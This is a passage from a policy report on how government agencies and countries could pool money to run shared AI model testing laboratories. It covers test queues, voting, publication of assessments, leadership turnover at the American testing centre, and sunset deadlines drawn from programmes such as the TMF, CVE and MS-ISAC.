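First come, first served is the easiest rule to check, but it encourages agencies to book tests they may never need. Ranking by contribution satisfies the biggest contributor, but in this case it leaves the most worrying model until last, while the benefits department gets an early test of a model that is almost certainly harmless.

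Ranking by risk protects the public best, but nobody knows how dangerous a model is before testing it, and every agency has a reason to exaggerate the risk. The laboratory's own staff should therefore do the ranking, using the same short screening test on every model. Ranking by risk could also put the benefits department last every month, even though it pays most of the bill.

One way to avoid this is to base the number of tests an agency gets each year on its contribution, and schedule the tests in order of risk. The two teams can test 32 models in 48 working weeks. The laboratory might reserve 12 of those tests for the most dangerous models, whichever agency asks, and divide the other 20 by contribution. The benefits department would then get 12, the cybersecurity agency six and the energy department two.

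A better timetable would help too. Three tests take 63 days of team time and two teams have 60 days between them, so the laboratory is only three team-days short. If both teams worked on the last model from day 22, they would finish on day 32. If they also cut each test by a day, they would finish all three on day 30. Real tests won't divide this neatly, but training the teams to share a model is worth trying before paying for a third team.

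### Lessons from a Turkish fishery

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how fishers, farmers and herders share a resource without ruining it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had done so for a long time under rules they wrote themselves. The lasting arrangements set clear limits on who could use the resource, gave users a say in the rules, watched for cheating, started with small penalties and settled disputes cheaply. Outside authorities also let the users make their own rules.

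One of her cases is a queueing problem. Fishers at Alanya, on Turkey's southern coast, used to fight over the best spots. They solved this by listing the spots and drawing lots for them each September. Each boat then moves one spot east every day until January and one spot west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the good spots. Enforcement takes almost no effort because the fisher whose turn it is will notice an intruder.

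A laboratory could copy this for models of similar risk by drawing lots and then rotating. It should also show every contributor the whole queue, so agencies notice if someone has jumped ahead of them.

Unlike a caught fish, a test result can serve every agency, so the laboratory needs to ration its teams' time but not their findings. Idle test teams waste money, though they don't destroy the resource as overfishing does, so an agency that can't use its place should have to pass it on. A developer can also refuse to lend its next model, so the rules have to suit a company that isn't a contributor.

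Fishers suffer if their own stock collapses, but most of the harm from a badly tested model falls on the public, which has no place in the queue. That is a good reason to publish results. Agencies within one government also share a superior who can quickly rewrite their rules, so they lack the freedom from outside interference that Ostrom's communities needed.

### Votes and exits

If contributors vote in proportion to their money, the benefits department wins every vote with its 60 per cent, and the other two agencies pay 40 per cent of the cost but can't change any result. Voting power doesn't closely match contributions even when no agency has a majority. If the shares were 45, 35 and 20 per cent, any two agencies could outvote the third, so the smallest contributor would have as much power as the largest.

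Equal votes create the opposite problem. The energy and cybersecurity agencies could outvote the benefits department and spend its money on tests it doesn't want, which would give it a strong reason to leave. An advisory board avoids both problems by leaving the decision to the lead agency. This is quick and fits the agency's legal responsibility for the money, but a contributor it ignores can only complain or leave.

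The yearly budget and work plan should probably require a double majority, with support from most of the agencies and from those that contribute most of the money. The benefits department could then block a plan alone, but it would need another agency's vote to pass one. If no plan passes, last year's should continue. The board can leave the daily queue to the published rule, and it should never vote on whether a model is dangerous.

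A contributor that leaves stops paying and often withdraws its specialists. The agreement should require at least one budget year's notice and specify when staff on loan return. Cash refunds are risky. Suppose the pool spends $5 million on secure rooms that will last five years, and an agency that paid 30 per cent of the cost leaves after two. Its share of the remaining value is $900,000. Paying that in cash would force the pool to cut tests and give the other contributors a reason to leave before the money ran out. It would be safer to hold the $900,000 as a credit that the agency can use if it rejoins.

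An agency that leaves should lose its vote and its reserved tests, but the laboratory should still warn it about dangerous models. The penalty for late payment should be milder, such as a reminder, then a lower place in the queue, and only then the loss of a vote.

### Who may see the model and the results

A developer that lends out an unreleased model will want to know who can use it. The agreement should name the people with access, not just their agencies. The laboratory should keep the model on its own machines and record every session.

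NIST is trying a related arrangement on a test platform called AITE. According to Defense One (2026), outside groups submit datasets that aren't public, each with a task suited to the data, and developers submit models to be tested on them. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen the answers in training. If NIST keeps both the data and the model on its own systems, neither side has to give its data or model to the other.

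Developers must also consider what the contributors will do with the results. After the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, another developer could conclude that volunteering a model for testing is risky, even if the centre's tests had little to do with the withdrawal. The government can't sensibly promise to ignore a dangerous result, but it can say in advance which agencies may act on one and give the developer the findings when those agencies receive them.

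Few people should see the full record of a hacking test, because it may contain working attack methods. But every contributor needs the test's conclusion to protect its own systems. Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the NSA decides when it is appropriate to share the new classified assessments with developers and researchers, as the Republican senator Ted Budd notes in a letter (Budd, 2026). One agency therefore controls the results of a process that three bodies run together. That may be right for the attack methods, but a shared laboratory shouldn't let one contributor withhold a basic warning from the others.

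### Three heads in four months

The American centre had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days. The White House asked him to resign after realizing he had worked there, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Some officials felt the decision came from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times.

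Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over that month and resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and still held both jobs in November.

Accounts of Fall's departure differ. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a department official said the appointment had been temporary from the start. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that Fall resigned, but also that the White House reportedly ousted him (Khanna, 2026). The department's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the months without a permanent successor.

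Having NIST's director, Raman, in charge gives the centre a leader with authority over the rest of the institute. But Raman also runs many other laboratories, and when their needs conflict with the centre's, nobody of equal rank can argue for the centre.

A funding agreement could reduce the damage from a vacancy by naming a deputy who takes over automatically, setting a deadline for finding a successor and giving contributors' scientists seats on the selection panel. These terms would not have saved Burns's job, because the White House outranks every agency that might have signed it.

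### The halt in published assessments

In May, White House officials told the centre to take down the announcement of its latest testing agreements while they finished the executive order, according to the Hindustan Times. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told it to stop publishing assessments. The public learned of both instructions from unnamed sources.

The centre did publish some assessments after that. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers the Chinese model that Hugging Face had used to analyse the break-in to its systems. Six days later it released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that the centre tested jointly with the British institute.

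Both exceptions concerned Chinese models, and NIST gave no reason for them. Officials may have approved these releases one at a time, or the halt may have applied mainly to American models. Either way, the public can't tell whether an American model with no published result passed, failed or was never tested.

The Kimi K3 report is evidence that a government can publish results that tell security managers a lot without teaching anyone to attack a computer. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models with their safeguards off. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so on 20.

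Members of both parties complained about the halt. In June Budd asked the administration to let the centre publish as much as possible, arguing that its work helps other researchers and had exposed weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Khanna wrote in August that the centre had reportedly also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to publish them "as appropriate". The main findings on GLM-5.2 cover its abilities and safeguards but not censorship, which is consistent with Khanna's complaint. The phrase "as appropriate" lets whoever is in charge decide whether to publish, and NIST's list of the centre's duties doesn't mention publishing its evaluations.

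In November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research. If "research" includes guidance, the report was too broad. The centre had helped write the October advice on incident response, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft that the centre released on 24 November for public comment until 22 February. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example to make a weapon. But NIST's list of AI news in early December showed no assessment of a model later than Kimi K3. This suggests that the centre had stopped publishing model assessments, but doesn't prove it, because the list is incomplete and leaves out GLM-5.2.

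A shared laboratory could publish its assessments by default. The developer might get ten days to point out errors and trade secrets, and any contributor could ask for a delay of up to 90 days by giving a written reason. When the delay ended, the laboratory would publish its conclusion, with attack methods removed. If a superior ordered it to stay silent, it would still disclose that it had a finished assessment and name the official withholding it.

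### Staff who report to the White House

On 12 October CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, relayed a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross may already have been helping to run the centre when he told it to stop publishing.

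The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former government officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

The Information reported that a White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. This argument has some merit, since the centre had so little part in the decisions on Mythos, and test results are of little use if they reach the president's advisers after the decision. Others told the Associated Press that a closer link could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

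Critics worry that officials could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, which pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. But the halt in publication makes that hard to check, and an informal reporting line leaves no record of who gave which instruction.

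The coordination problem can be solved without the White House supervising the testers. A liaison officer could attend the meetings where decisions are made and present the centre's results, while the scientists who run the tests report only to the centre's director. The White House could still choose which models it wants tested first, but it would have no part in scoring them. The centre would keep a written record of every request.

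### The British institute

UK AISI publishes more than the American centre, and OpenAI and Anthropic include some of UK AISI's findings in their own safety documents. The public therefore gets information about American companies' models that the American centre hasn't supplied. Publication through a company's safety document isn't fully independent, though, because the company writes it and can leave out findings it dislikes.

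The joint test of Kimi K3 suggests another protection, since one government can't easily suppress a result that two governments own. It is impossible to know whether the British institute's involvement helped get the report released during the American halt, but an agreement that lets either partner publish would make a future halt harder to enforce.

The British institute has no more legal protection than the American one. Ministers can change its leadership, budget or publication policy without a new law, so it will remain open about its work only while they find that useful. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work towards crime and national security, away from matters such as bias.

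### What an agreement can promise and what needs a law

An agreement works best for disputes between contributors, because each contributor loses something by breaking the rules. It offers little protection against anyone who can give orders to all of them.

| Decision | What a funding agreement can do | What needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Set the order of tests and each agency's yearly share | A duty on other agencies to wait for a result |
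| Access | Name who may see models and results | Penalties for misuse, and extra protection from disclosure laws |
| Publication | Set a schedule and send every contributor a copy | A duty to publish that officials can't waive in private |
| Appointment of the head | Name a deputy and a selection panel | A fixed term, and reasons to Congress for any dismissal |
| Audit | Open the accounts and repeat a sample of tests | Power to demand records from an unwilling agency |
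| Exit | Set a notice period and rules for equipment | A commitment of money for future years |

An auditor from outside the lead agency should check the laboratory's spending, check whether it followed its queue, and have another team repeat perhaps one test in ten. One audit that every contributor accepts would cost less than several separate ones.

Congress can also investigate, but members of the minority party can't force a department to hand over records. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the Commerce Department hadn't formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). When Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, they will be able to issue subpoenas through its committees.

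In August, five Democratic senators wrote that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating advanced models "requires a statutory framework", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Transformer similarly argues that H.R. 9363, the bill to establish the centre in law, would help the centre attract staff and give it some protection from politics. But the law would also have to specify when the centre publishes, who can delay a report and what happens when the director leaves, because establishing the centre in law would not by itself have kept Burns in the job or the assessments public.

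The executive branch may ignore even a specific law. Presidents must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without doing so, and a federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Congress may get further by holding back part of the money for the Commerce Secretary's own office until the centre has published its finished assessments, or given the committees a written reason for each one it withholds.

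## Time limits and what happens when they run out

The rules for running a shared laboratory last only as long as its money and legal authority. An end date makes a pool easier to start because no contributor has to promise money forever. But someone has to renew or close the pool on time. In 2025 and 2026, four shared American technology programmes reached a deadline without a settled plan for what came next. Two temporarily lost their legal authority, one came within a day of losing its operator, and one lost its federal money and began charging its members.

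A fixed term can still suit AI testing, provided the renewal decision comes well before the term ends and the founding law specifies what happens if nobody decides.

### Five kinds of deadline

Officials call many arrangements "time-limited", but what stops on the final day varies a great deal.

| Form | What stops on the date | What can continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring authorization | Legal permission for some or all of the activity | Often everything, if Congress keeps providing money | The TMF's power to make new investments |
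| Deadline for committing money | New contracts and grants | Payments on contracts already signed | Deposits in the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund |
| Fixed-term contract | The contractor's duty to do the work | The programme, if another contract is ready | The CVE catalogue of software flaws |
| Pilot with a planned decision | The trial | Whatever the decision-makers keep | The National AI Research Resource pilot |
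| Review without expiry | Nothing | Everything, unless somebody acts on the review | A law that requires an outside report every five years |

An expired authorization is often harmless because Congress can keep funding the programme anyway. Nearly a third of the money it approved through its yearly spending laws for fiscal 2025 went to such programmes, according to Congressional Budget Office figures cited in FedScoop's *Congress earmarks $5M for TMF in fiscal 2026 funding bills*. Funding alone wasn't enough for the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), because the 2017 law that created it also set an end date for its power to make new investments. In January 2026, appropriators agreed on another $5 million for the fund even though it couldn't award any new projects at the time.

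Anyone drafting a law for an AI testing centre should therefore be careful about which provision has the expiry date. If only the authorization of appropriations expires, the centre can keep working as long as Congress funds it, but if its power to test models expires, it can't keep testing them even with funding.

A deadline for committing money affects staff more than contractors. Federal agencies generally have five years after an appropriation expires to pay for commitments they made before it expired. A centre can therefore sign a testing contract in the last month and pay for the work later, if it genuinely needs the work when it signs. It can't commit money for future salaries this way, because salaries become due as people work. Managers of a pool close to its deadline will be tempted to replace staff scientists with contractors, even where the scientists would do the job better.

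A centre's legal basis and its funding can also expire on different dates. Under H.R. 9363, the American centre's legal basis would probably lapse some months before its authorized funding. NIST could presumably keep the centre open under its general powers, as it does today, but it would be better not to leave that to legal interpretation.

### The argument over sunset clauses

A law with a sunset clause ends unless Congress and the president agree to keep it, whereas an ordinary law continues until they change it. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) argues that temporary laws are especially useful for newly recognized risks. Legislators know little about such a risk at first, and they may overreact to a recent disaster. A temporary law lets them act, see what happens and decide again with better information.

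Time limits suit government AI testing because nobody yet knows whether it will find dangers that developers miss, or whether a few years of work will produce tests that industry can run itself. An end date means somebody has to ask these questions. It also makes the first agreement easier to reach, since an agency that doubts it will need AI testing in 2032 may still be willing to pay until 2029.

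Temporary laws may be easier to pass. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel studied bills from the 2007–2008 Congress in *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (2015) and found that those with a sunset provision were more likely to pass. Sponsors choose which bills get an end date, so it's hard to be sure how much of the difference is due to the date itself.

The record on forced review is weaker. In the late 1970s, many American states adopted sunset laws that closed agencies automatically unless the legislature renewed them. By 1990, when Richard Kearney surveyed the results in *Sunset*, about a dozen of the 36 states with such laws had repealed or suspended them, largely because the reviews took so much time and money. Reviewing one AI testing centre every five years would take much less work than reviewing every licensing board in a state. But it would still require staff who understand the subject,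 and the people who understand it best will often work for the centre or the companies it tests.

The usual objection to time limits is that they encourage lobbying, because each renewal gives interest groups another chance to ask for changes and gives legislators something to trade. Rebecca Kysar made this argument about temporary tax breaks in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006). Gersen answers this kind of criticism by arguing that a group should pay less for five years of a benefit than for a permanent one, so several small lobbying efforts needn't add up to more than one big one. That seems right for a benefit that a group is trying to win. It is less reassuring for an AI evaluator, because companies that dislike the centre may need only to delay a vote until Congress runs out of time.

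Whether a sunset is worth the risk depends on how much a mistaken lapse would cost. Suppose a centre costs $60 million a year and has a 30 per cent chance of turning out not to be worth the money. If a useless centre would stay open without a sunset, closing it at the end of the first term saves $300 million over the next five years, so the expected saving is $90 million. Suppose also that a useful centre has a 10 per cent chance of closing by accident for a year. If it is worth *V* million dollars a year, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.1 × (*V* − 60) million dollars.

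The two are equal when *V* is about $1.35 billion. With a one-year term, the expected saving per renewal falls to $18 million and the break-even value to about $317 million. These figures are invented and assume that the review reaches the right answer. But they show why frequent deadlines are a poor choice for anything important, because each one brings the same risk of an accident and saves less money. A centre that might prevent even one very costly attack should have few deadlines.

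### The staffing problem

A time limit reduces what a fund can do long before the fund expires. If a five-year fund takes 12 months to recruit staff and obtain their security clearances, and struggles to hire during its last 18 months, it operates at full strength for only 30 of its 60 months.

Neither assumption is extreme. New staff may need security clearances before they can see the most sensitive tests. Near the end of the funding, few specialists will leave a secure job for one that may end within a year, and existing staff will start considering other jobs.

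If those two periods stay the same, a term of *T* months has *T* − 30 months at full strength.

| Length of the fund | Months at full strength | Share of the term |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 | 17% |
| 5 years | 30 | 50% |
| 7 years | 54 | 64% |
| 10 years | 90 | 75% |

The months without full staffing are still useful. If staffing rises evenly from nothing to full strength in the first year, and falls evenly to half strength by the end, a five-year fund provides the equivalent of 49.5 months of full staffing. For the 100-person centre that Egan and colleagues propose, that is about 412 person-years out of 500. The fund saves some of the money for the missing 88 because the payroll shrinks when people leave. But it still has to pay for secure rooms and computers, and it loses its most experienced people when its tests should be at their best.

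When Congress renews the fund matters almost as much as how long the term is. If Congress renews the five-year fund after 42 months, before hiring gets difficult, the centre operates at full capacity for 90 months over ten years. If Congress waits until the final week, and the centre then needs another year to fill vacant posts, it does so for only 60 months, even though it never closes.

A pool can reduce the problem by borrowing specialists who have permanent jobs to return to, and by paying people to stay. A bonus of a quarter of the $190,000 salary in Egan and colleagues' budget, paid only to staff who stay until the end, would cost $4.75 million for 100 people, or about a seventh of one year's staff costs. That might keep someone who likes the work and is worried about a gap between jobs, but probably not someone leaving for an AI company.

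### The TMF and the information-sharing law

The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) had supporters in both parties and in the technology industry, but its authority still expired on 12 December 2025. The fund held nearly $200 million at the time, according to FedScoop's *Congress tees up spending package to extend TMF authorization through September*. Congress could have extended the authority without appropriating new money.

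The fund lapsed by default because Congress did not renew it. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, had introduced renewal bills in three successive Congresses, but none passed the Senate, where some appropriators had resisted them. An attempt to add the renewal to the yearly defence bill also failed. Some people in the industry blamed the 43-day government shutdown that autumn, which delayed matters other than funding until the end of the year.

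The lapse did not cancel existing projects. Without authorization, the fund's board can still oversee investments it has made but can't make new ones, according to a technology trade coalition's letter described in MeriTalk's *Senate Funding Plan Extends TMF, Cyber Authorities Into December*. The lapse therefore hurts agencies waiting for an award more than those that already have their money.

Another shared programme faced a similar problem when the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September 2025, just as the shutdown began. Congress had passed the law for ten years. Often called CISA 2015, though it is separate from the agency CISA, it protects companies that share technical details of cyber threats with the government and one another. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), it shields them from certain antitrust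 and privacy claims and exempts what they share from public-records requests.

| Period | TMF's power to make new investments | Protections for sharing threat information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | In force | Lapsed |
| 13 November to 12 December 2025 | In force | In force |
| 13 December 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Lapsed | In force |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed | Lapsed |
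| From 3 February 2026 | In force | In force |

President Trump ended the overlapping lapses on 3 February by signing a spending package that extended both authorities to 30 September. The package renewed the information-sharing law retroactively, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). That helps companies that kept sharing during the gap, but a company lawyer deciding in October 2025 whether to keep sharing couldn't have known that Congress would later cover the risk.

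The first lapse seems to have had only a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies probably expected a renewal and kept sharing for those six weeks out of habit and under existing contracts. New arrangements have fewer established habits and contracts to rely on. In July 2026, industry groups warned House leaders that Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the law's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A company that has shared data with the FBI for ten years may keep sharing through a short gap, but one deciding whether to join a month-old clearinghouse could reasonably wait.

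The law's repeated expiry is a fair test of the claim that sunsets force legislators to review what they have passed. It has prompted some serious work. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the law through 2035, add a definition of AI, update the procedures for sharing, and require the government to be able to share threat information in real time. But none of this has become law. The extensions in November 2025 and February 2026 changed only the law's expiry date.

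Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has been able to hold up the longer renewal. He wants any long-term extension to include limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of having threatened free speech, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The Biden administration denied that the agency's work on disinformation had threatened free speech, and top cyber officials in the Trump administration have asked for a simple extension. Paul's complaint concerns the agency's past conduct more than the legal protections for companies. An AI testing centre with an expiry date would face the same risk, since a committee chairman could hold up its renewal over export controls or political bias in chatbots.

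### The December 2026 deadline

Congress nearly repeated the lapse in the autumn of 2026. In July the House passed a stopgap, a bill that keeps the government funded at roughly current levels for a few months. The bill left out both the TMF and the information-sharing law, according to GovCIO Media's *Technology Modernization Fund Awaits Congress’ Next Move*. The Senate wrote its own version that included them, and the House accepted it on 1 September by 370 votes to 48, as MeriTalk's *House Passes Stopgap Funding Bill With Key Tech Program Extensions* reports. This extended both authorities to 11 December.

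This gave the TMF another ten weeks. Its acting director, Jessie Posilkin, had described a "very narrow window" for new investments before the September deadline, and said the fund would meet as much of the agencies' need as it could in that time. On 2 October, two days after the authority would have lapsed, *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reported four new awards worth $83 million. The deadline may have helped get those decisions made. But a fund that advances money for multi-year projects can't plan sensibly ten weeks at a time, and an agency has little reason to spend months on a proposal if the board may be unable to approve it.

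Congress had not enacted another extension by 5 December. Two days earlier, Senate Majority Leader John Thune had taken the first procedural step towards a single bill that would fund the government and might also include the defence and farm bills (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Senators were still arguing over money for the war with Iran. Representative Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat, expected the stopgap to run into March (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*).

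A further stopgap would extend the TMF and the information-sharing law only if it named them, which the House's July bill did not do. If Congress extended both into March, the TMF would have its fourth expiry date in under 16 months, and the information-sharing law would have its fifth in about 18 months. The information-sharing law could still get its ten-year renewal if negotiators kept the House's provision in the final defence bill.

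### A contract that nearly ran out

A programme can suddenly lose its funding without any action by Congress. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a unique number, so that security teams and their software can tell when they are dealing with the same one. NIST's vulnerability database adds details to these entries. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the CVE catalogue under a contract with CISA.

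On 15 April 2025, the security industry learned from a letter by MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum that MITRE's contract for the CVE program was about to expire without a renewal. MITRE said that if the contract lapsed, it would stop adding new flaws to the CVE catalogue and the website would eventually go offline, although old records would remain available elsewhere. That evening, hours before the deadline, CISA used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it for 11 months, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*.

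Accounts of the cause differ. Barsoum said CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the work going. Matt Hartman, then acting head of CISA's cybersecurity division, said the problem was with administering the contract, not funding, and that CISA had resolved it before any lapse. Both could be true if CISA had money in its budget but hadn't yet committed it to the contract. Either way, the people who depended on the catalogue had one day's public warning.

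The scare prompted several members of CVE's board to announce a nonprofit CVE Foundation, which they had spent a year planning. They argued that a catalogue the whole world uses shouldn't depend on a single government sponsor. A foundation could collect money from several governments and companies, but it would have to persuade them to pay for something they can use for free.

Brumfield reports in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry. The board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a news story reposted on longform.social. Brumfield's sources say the catalogue also seems to have moved from optional spending to a protected line in CISA's budget.

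That is a clear improvement, but outsiders can't judge how strong the protection is. Even the programme's board had not seen the new contract's terms, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*. The programme's budget line also depends on CISA's overall budget, which the administration wants to cut. A pool for AI testing should show its contributors the end date of every contract it relies on, including those for computers and secure rooms, and tell them at least a year ahead if a contract has no replacement.

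### When the members have to pay

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) continued to operate after its federal funding ended. It is run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security and helps state, local and tribal governments defend their computers. With federal support, it gave free monitoring and other help to as many as 19,000 organizations. SC Media's *Senator introduces bill to restore cybersecurity funding for state and local governments* reports that the first cut came in March 2025. MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program* reports that the Department of Homeland Security withdrew the rest on 30 September and that MS-ISAC turned to membership fees.

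Charging members lets a government stop paying for the service and lets users decide whether it is worth the fee. But a fee tends to drive out the members that a pool most needs to protect. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, says the change to paid membership left many small and rural communities without affordable help. A town with no security staff needs the service more than a large state does and has less money to buy it. If attackers use the town's computers to reach the state's, the state suffers too, which is the weakest-link problem again.

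Fees can also rise as members leave. Warner's bill would provide $50 million a year. If 19,000 members split that equally, each would pay about $2,600. If half of them left and the total cost stayed the same, the rest would each pay about $5,300, and more would leave. A real fee would vary with a member's size, and some costs would fall with membership, but monitoring software and night staff cost about as much for 10,000 members as for 19,000.

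Federal grants might have eased the change. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which manages cybersecurity grants to states, at first banned recipients from spending them on MS-ISAC services. It then clarified that they could buy individual products through a membership organization but not pay a fee that bundles services together, because FEMA can't tell whether a bundle's price is reasonable, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). The Center for Internet Security, which runs MS-ISAC, announces in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that governments can use the grants for membership too, so a small town may not know which account to follow.

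Warner's bill would make the services free again and require CISA to try to win back members that left. Keeping members through a planned change would be cheaper than winning them back later. A pool that expects to move from public money to fees should publish its prices at least one budget year ahead, check that its members can legally pay them, and keep a subsidy for those that can't.

### Ways to soften the cliff

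The remedies overlap, but each addresses a different part of these problems. A cash reserve, for example, would not have helped the TMF, which had plenty of money but no authority to award it.

| Remedy | What it could have done in these cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early decision date | Moved both renewal debates away from the 2025 shutdown | Congress can ignore it |
| One automatic extension | Covered all three lapses in legal authority | Makes delay less painful |
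| Wind-down reserve | Given MS-ISAC's members time to budget for fees | Useless if the power to spend has expired |
| Staggered terms | Kept one missed vote from threatening several programmes | Each part needs its own renewal |
| Named permanent home | Told CVE's users who would take over if the contract ended | Can fix a poor arrangement in place |

An early decision date helps staffing most. The law could require an independent review after three years of a five-year term and a decision six months later, leaving 18 months before the term ends. But by the decision date the centre would have been at full strength for only 30 months, and some of its most useful results might not be available. A seven-year term with the same 18 months' notice would give the reviewers up to 54 months of full-strength work to judge. Congress can't force a future Congress to vote on time, but it can set a deadline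 for the review and promise the renewal bill a quick hearing.

To guard against neglect, the law would automatically extend the programme for 12 months at its current budget if Congress had neither renewed nor ended it by the deadline. Such a rule would have extended the information-sharing law to 30 September 2026 and the TMF to 12 December 2026 without a gap. But the dispute with Paul would still have been unresolved when the information-sharing law's extra year ended. Congress should therefore allow only one automatic extension, because an unlimited series would in effect make the programme permanent while leaving its staff unsure of its future.

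Contributors to a pool can write a similar extension into their own agreement, though agencies still can't promise money that Congress hasn't appropriated. The extension would keep the queue, the access rules and each agency's share of the costs in place while they negotiate.

A wind-down reserve pays for an orderly end by letting staff finish tests they have started, hand over records and find other work. For Egan and colleagues' 100-person centre, three months of staff costs come to $8.55 million, which it could build up over five years by setting aside $1.71 million a year, or 5 per cent of the payroll. A laboratory that holds an unreleased model without safeguards also has to guard it until somebody returns or destroys every copy, and that job in particular should not fall to unpaid volunteers. Congress would have to make both the reserve and the authority to spend it last beyond the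 main deadline.

Staggered terms reduce the damage when one contributor refuses to renew. If five contributors each pledge $10 million a year for five years and their terms all end together, each can wait to see what the others do, and the pool may lose everything at once. If one pledge ends each year, the pool loses a fifth of its income when a contributor refuses, and has time to find a replacement. Staggered terms suit foundations and companies better than federal agencies on yearly budgets.

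Staggering the legal authorities' expiry dates is a harder choice. The TMF and the information-sharing law now depend on the same bills, so one failed vote could end both. But inclusion in bills that Congress had to pass also saved them, after Mace's separate bills for the TMF had failed three times. A small AI testing programme would have trouble getting the Senate's attention by itself, so it would be better to put its renewal in a large, regular bill, with an automatic extension in case that bill is late.

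Finally, the founding law can name a permanent home for any work that should continue after the fund ends. In June 2026, lawmakers considered a similar step for the vulnerability catalogue, with a plan to write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). In August, officials warned that rigid rules could limit the programme's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). That concern is reasonable for AI testing too, because a method fixed in law could be out of date before the first review.

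The law can avoid this by naming who takes over and letting them choose the methods. For an American AI fund, NIST could take over the public tests and the software that runs them, and the Energy Department's laboratories could take over the classified ones. Each would need a small line in its own budget before the fund closes, because a test suite will soon be of little use if nobody has money to update it.

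## Pooling money across countries

Countries can gain from sharing AI tests for the same reasons that agencies within one government can, but no higher authority can settle their disputes or make them pay. So far, governments have been fairly willing to pool research grants and test methods, but they have kept most of their secrets and emergency money to themselves.

### What changes when the contributors are governments

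Congress can pass a law that lets two American departments combine their money. Britain and Canada have no common legislature, so each has to find its share in its own budget and on its own calendar. The financial year begins in April in both countries, in July in Australia and in October in the United States. A joint fund that needs to sign contracts in April may have to wait six months for new American money, and longer if Congress passes its spending bills late.

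Governments also can't freely share some of the knowledge that matters most. American law tightly restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons. Britain can receive some of it under a 1958 defence agreement, but most countries that test AI models have no similar agreement. A laboratory shared by ten countries therefore couldn't run the best American tests of AI models for nuclear risks unless most of its members agreed not to see the questions or the answers.

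A treaty can oblige its members to pay, but countries choose whether to join and can leave later. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026 without having paid its dues for 2024 and 2025. An international pool has to be able to keep operating if it loses its largest contributor.

### One country runs a fund that others join

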